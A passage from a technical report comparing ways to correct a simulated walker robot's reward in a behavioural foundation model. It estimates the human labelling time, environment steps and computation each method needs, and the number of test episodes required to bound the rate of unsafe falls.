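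Fine-tuning can also keep the old reward and learn only the correction. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds a learned term to an existing reward and trains that term on comparisons. This worked much better than fine-tuning the old reward model on the comparisons. Like a zero-shot agent's additive embeddings, this approach avoids the need to specify the speed reward again.

*Residual Reward Models* used 500 comparisons to train a walker to walk, 1,000 for a quadruped, and 5,000 to 10,000 for robot-arm tasks. If a person took 10 seconds for each comparison, the walker's 500 would take 1.4 hours. That is close to the lower end of the earlier estimate for inferring an embedding from human ratings, although the tasks and the type of label differ.

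People may not have to make every comparison themselves. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) had a small vision-language model compare clips and consulted a more reliable source only when the model was uncertain. On robot-arm tasks, this cut queries to that source by up to 80% while matching or exceeding the performance of earlier methods. The resulting preferences could train a reward model for either route.

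### Labels near the policy's own states

The shared-model argument assumes that both routes need an equally good reward model, but fine-tuning may work with a less general one. A policy's return depends only on the states it visits. To learn that the upright run is better than the lurch, the agent needs accurate rewards for the states in those two gaits and in the gaits it tries in between. An incorrect reward for a headstand doesn't matter if none of these policies performs one.

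Zero-shot inference, by contrast, averages over the whole pretraining dataset. If the correction is as rare as the walker's, a labeller that flags 1% of harmless states produces ten false alarms for every correct flag, which makes it far too inaccurate for zero-shot inference. The same labeller would be quite good for fine-tuning on recordings of a gait that should be flagged in 20% of its steps, because it would produce up to 25 correct flags for every false alarm.

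Labels from the agent's own runs are also faster to collect. By the earlier estimates, finding about 100 affected states takes an hour in recordings of the faulty gait, 3.9 hours in the stored data with a filter, and 194 hours in the stored data without one.

A good starting policy can further reduce the need for human feedback. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) first learns a policy from demonstrations and then improves it with comparisons. The paper proves regret bounds that shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. In its simulations, combining demonstrations and comparisons led to lower regret than using either alone. The paper does not start from a zero-shot policy, but such a policy should help in a similar way, because the agent would spend less time on obviously bad behaviour.

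The policy visits different states as fine-tuning changes its behaviour. Once the agent has stopped lurching, it may find a gait that nobody has labelled. The reward model could wrongly give this gait a high reward, and training would then reinforce it. The owner therefore has to label new frames as the agent improves. In *Residual Reward Models*, the walker received comparisons in batches of 50, with one batch every 20,000 steps, so 500 comparisons took ten rounds.

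The advantage also does not depend on changing all the policy's parameters, since latent adaptation and OpTI-BFM, which obtains labels while it searches for an embedding, both learn from the agent's own steps. Offline retraining gets less of the advantage because it evaluates behaviour from throughout the stored data, so the policy can learn to reach any state in that data that the model has wrongly left unpenalised.

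The size of the saving is uncertain. Sikchi and colleagues trained with the true reward, not a reward model fitted to human labels, so their results show how quickly each method learns but not how many human labels it needs. If the reward is a black box, as *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* describes, the zero-shot agent also loses part of its advantage of needing less interaction.

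### Checking the new policy

The owner has to test the resulting policy whichever method they choose. An accurate reward can still lead to a bad policy, and a policy with a high average return can still occasionally produce a dangerous episode.

Suppose an episode counts as a violation if the torso is dangerously low at any point. If the true violation rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in 300 episodes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is just under 1%. After 300 episodes without a violation, the owner can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. One violation in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 episodes without a violation.

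For the walker, 300 episodes are 300,000 steps. A program can check the torso's height at every step. If only a person can recognise a violation, someone has to watch the episodes. If the robot runs at 50 steps per second, each episode lasts 20 seconds, so watching all 300 takes 1 hour and 40 minutes.

The policy must stay the same throughout the test, so episodes from ReLA or LoLA don't count, because the embedding was still changing. If the policy changes, the owner has to start again with new episodes. The owner should also be careful about testing many candidates. A policy with a violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the test, but if the owner tests ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. This is a particular risk with zero-shot agents because producing new candidates takes almost no effort.

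The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, 300 clean episodes in the simulator don't establish a rate for the physical robot.

### The walker's bill

The four cases below differ in who judges the states and in whether the features can express the correction. In the first three, some combination of features marks the penalised states, so the correction lies in the feature span.

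1. A program computes the penalty from the torso's height.
2. People judge random stored states for alarming movement, which occurs in 0.1% of them.
3. People judge only selected states for the same correction.
4. A program computes the penalty, but the features shrink it from 10 to 0.5.

The human times are based on several assumptions. Writing and checking a program takes half an hour, and each human label takes 7 seconds. When humans provide labels, a reward model supplies any further rewards. For selected labels, the owner either applies the filter to the stored data or labels 500 frames from the agent's own runs before adaptation and another 500 during it.

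| Human time and labels | Zero-shot inference | Latent adaptation | Offline retraining | Full online fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 h, no human labels | 0.5 h, none | 0.5 h, none | 0.5 h, none |
| Random human labels | 194 h, 100,000 labels | 194 h, 100,000 | 194 h, 100,000 | 194 h, 100,000 |
| Selected human labels | 3.9 h, 2,000 labels | 1.9 h, 1,000 | 3.9 h, 2,000 | 1.9 h, 1,000 |
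| Program, correction outside the span | 0.5 h, no human labels | 0.5 h, none | 0.5 h, none | 0.5 h, none |
| Verification, added to every case | 0 h by program, 1.7 h by a person | Same | Same | Same |

The other costs depend mainly on the adaptation method. The table assumes 20 episodes of LoLA for latent adaptation and 300 episodes for full fine-tuning. The seven-hour figure for offline retraining is taken from the conventional imitation method described earlier.

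| Route | Rewards used | Environment steps, without verification | With verification | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot inference | 50,000 | 0 | 300,000 | Seconds |
| Latent adaptation (LoLA) | 70,000 | 20,000 | 320,000 | About 10 seconds |
| Offline retraining | 5 million | 0 | 300,000 | About 7 hours (assumed) |
| Full online fine-tuning | 350,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | About 6 hours |

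The reward counts for the two online routes include 50,000 for the initial zero-shot embedding. When humans provide the labels, running the reward model adds some computation.

The expected scores are even rougher. They are based on the assumptions that offline retraining finds the upright run, which scores 2.5 per step under the corrected reward, and that a zero-shot agent reaches 81% of that score, the benchmark average. LoLA adds between nothing, as in Asadulaev and colleagues' walker tests, and 10%, as in Sikchi and colleagues' walker tests.

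| Route | Expected score, correction in the span | Expected score, correction outside the span |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot inference | 2.0 | 1.0, because the walker keeps lurching |
| Latent adaptation (LoLA) | 2.0 to 2.2 | 1.0 to 2.2, depending on whether it finds the upright run |
| Offline retraining | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Full online fine-tuning | Up to 2.5, after an early drop | Up to 2.5, after an early drop |

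When a program can compute the correction, zero-shot inference and retraining take about the same amount of human time. Zero-shot inference saves six or seven hours of computation, but retraining can run unattended overnight and probably gives a better gait. The saving matters more if the owner expects to revise the reward ten times in an afternoon.

Selecting which states to label saves about 190 hours, while fine-tuning on labels from the agent's own runs saves only another two. The extra two hours assume that two rounds of 500 frames are enough. If fine-tuning took four rounds, the owner would label 2,000 states, as many as for zero-shot inference.

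Verification also narrows the relative gap in interaction between zero-shot inference and LoLA. LoLA needs 20,000 steps and zero-shot inference needs none, but verification raises the totals to 320,000 and 300,000, a difference of less than 7%. Full fine-tuning still takes twice as many steps as zero-shot inference, and its early drop in performance makes many of those steps riskier on a physical robot.

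If the correction lies outside the span, the owner can find this out before running a full test. The uncorrected lurch has a low torso in a fifth of its steps, so one episode is enough to show that the new embedding has failed. The owner can then reuse the program or reward model for latent adaptation or retraining, without specifying the correction again.
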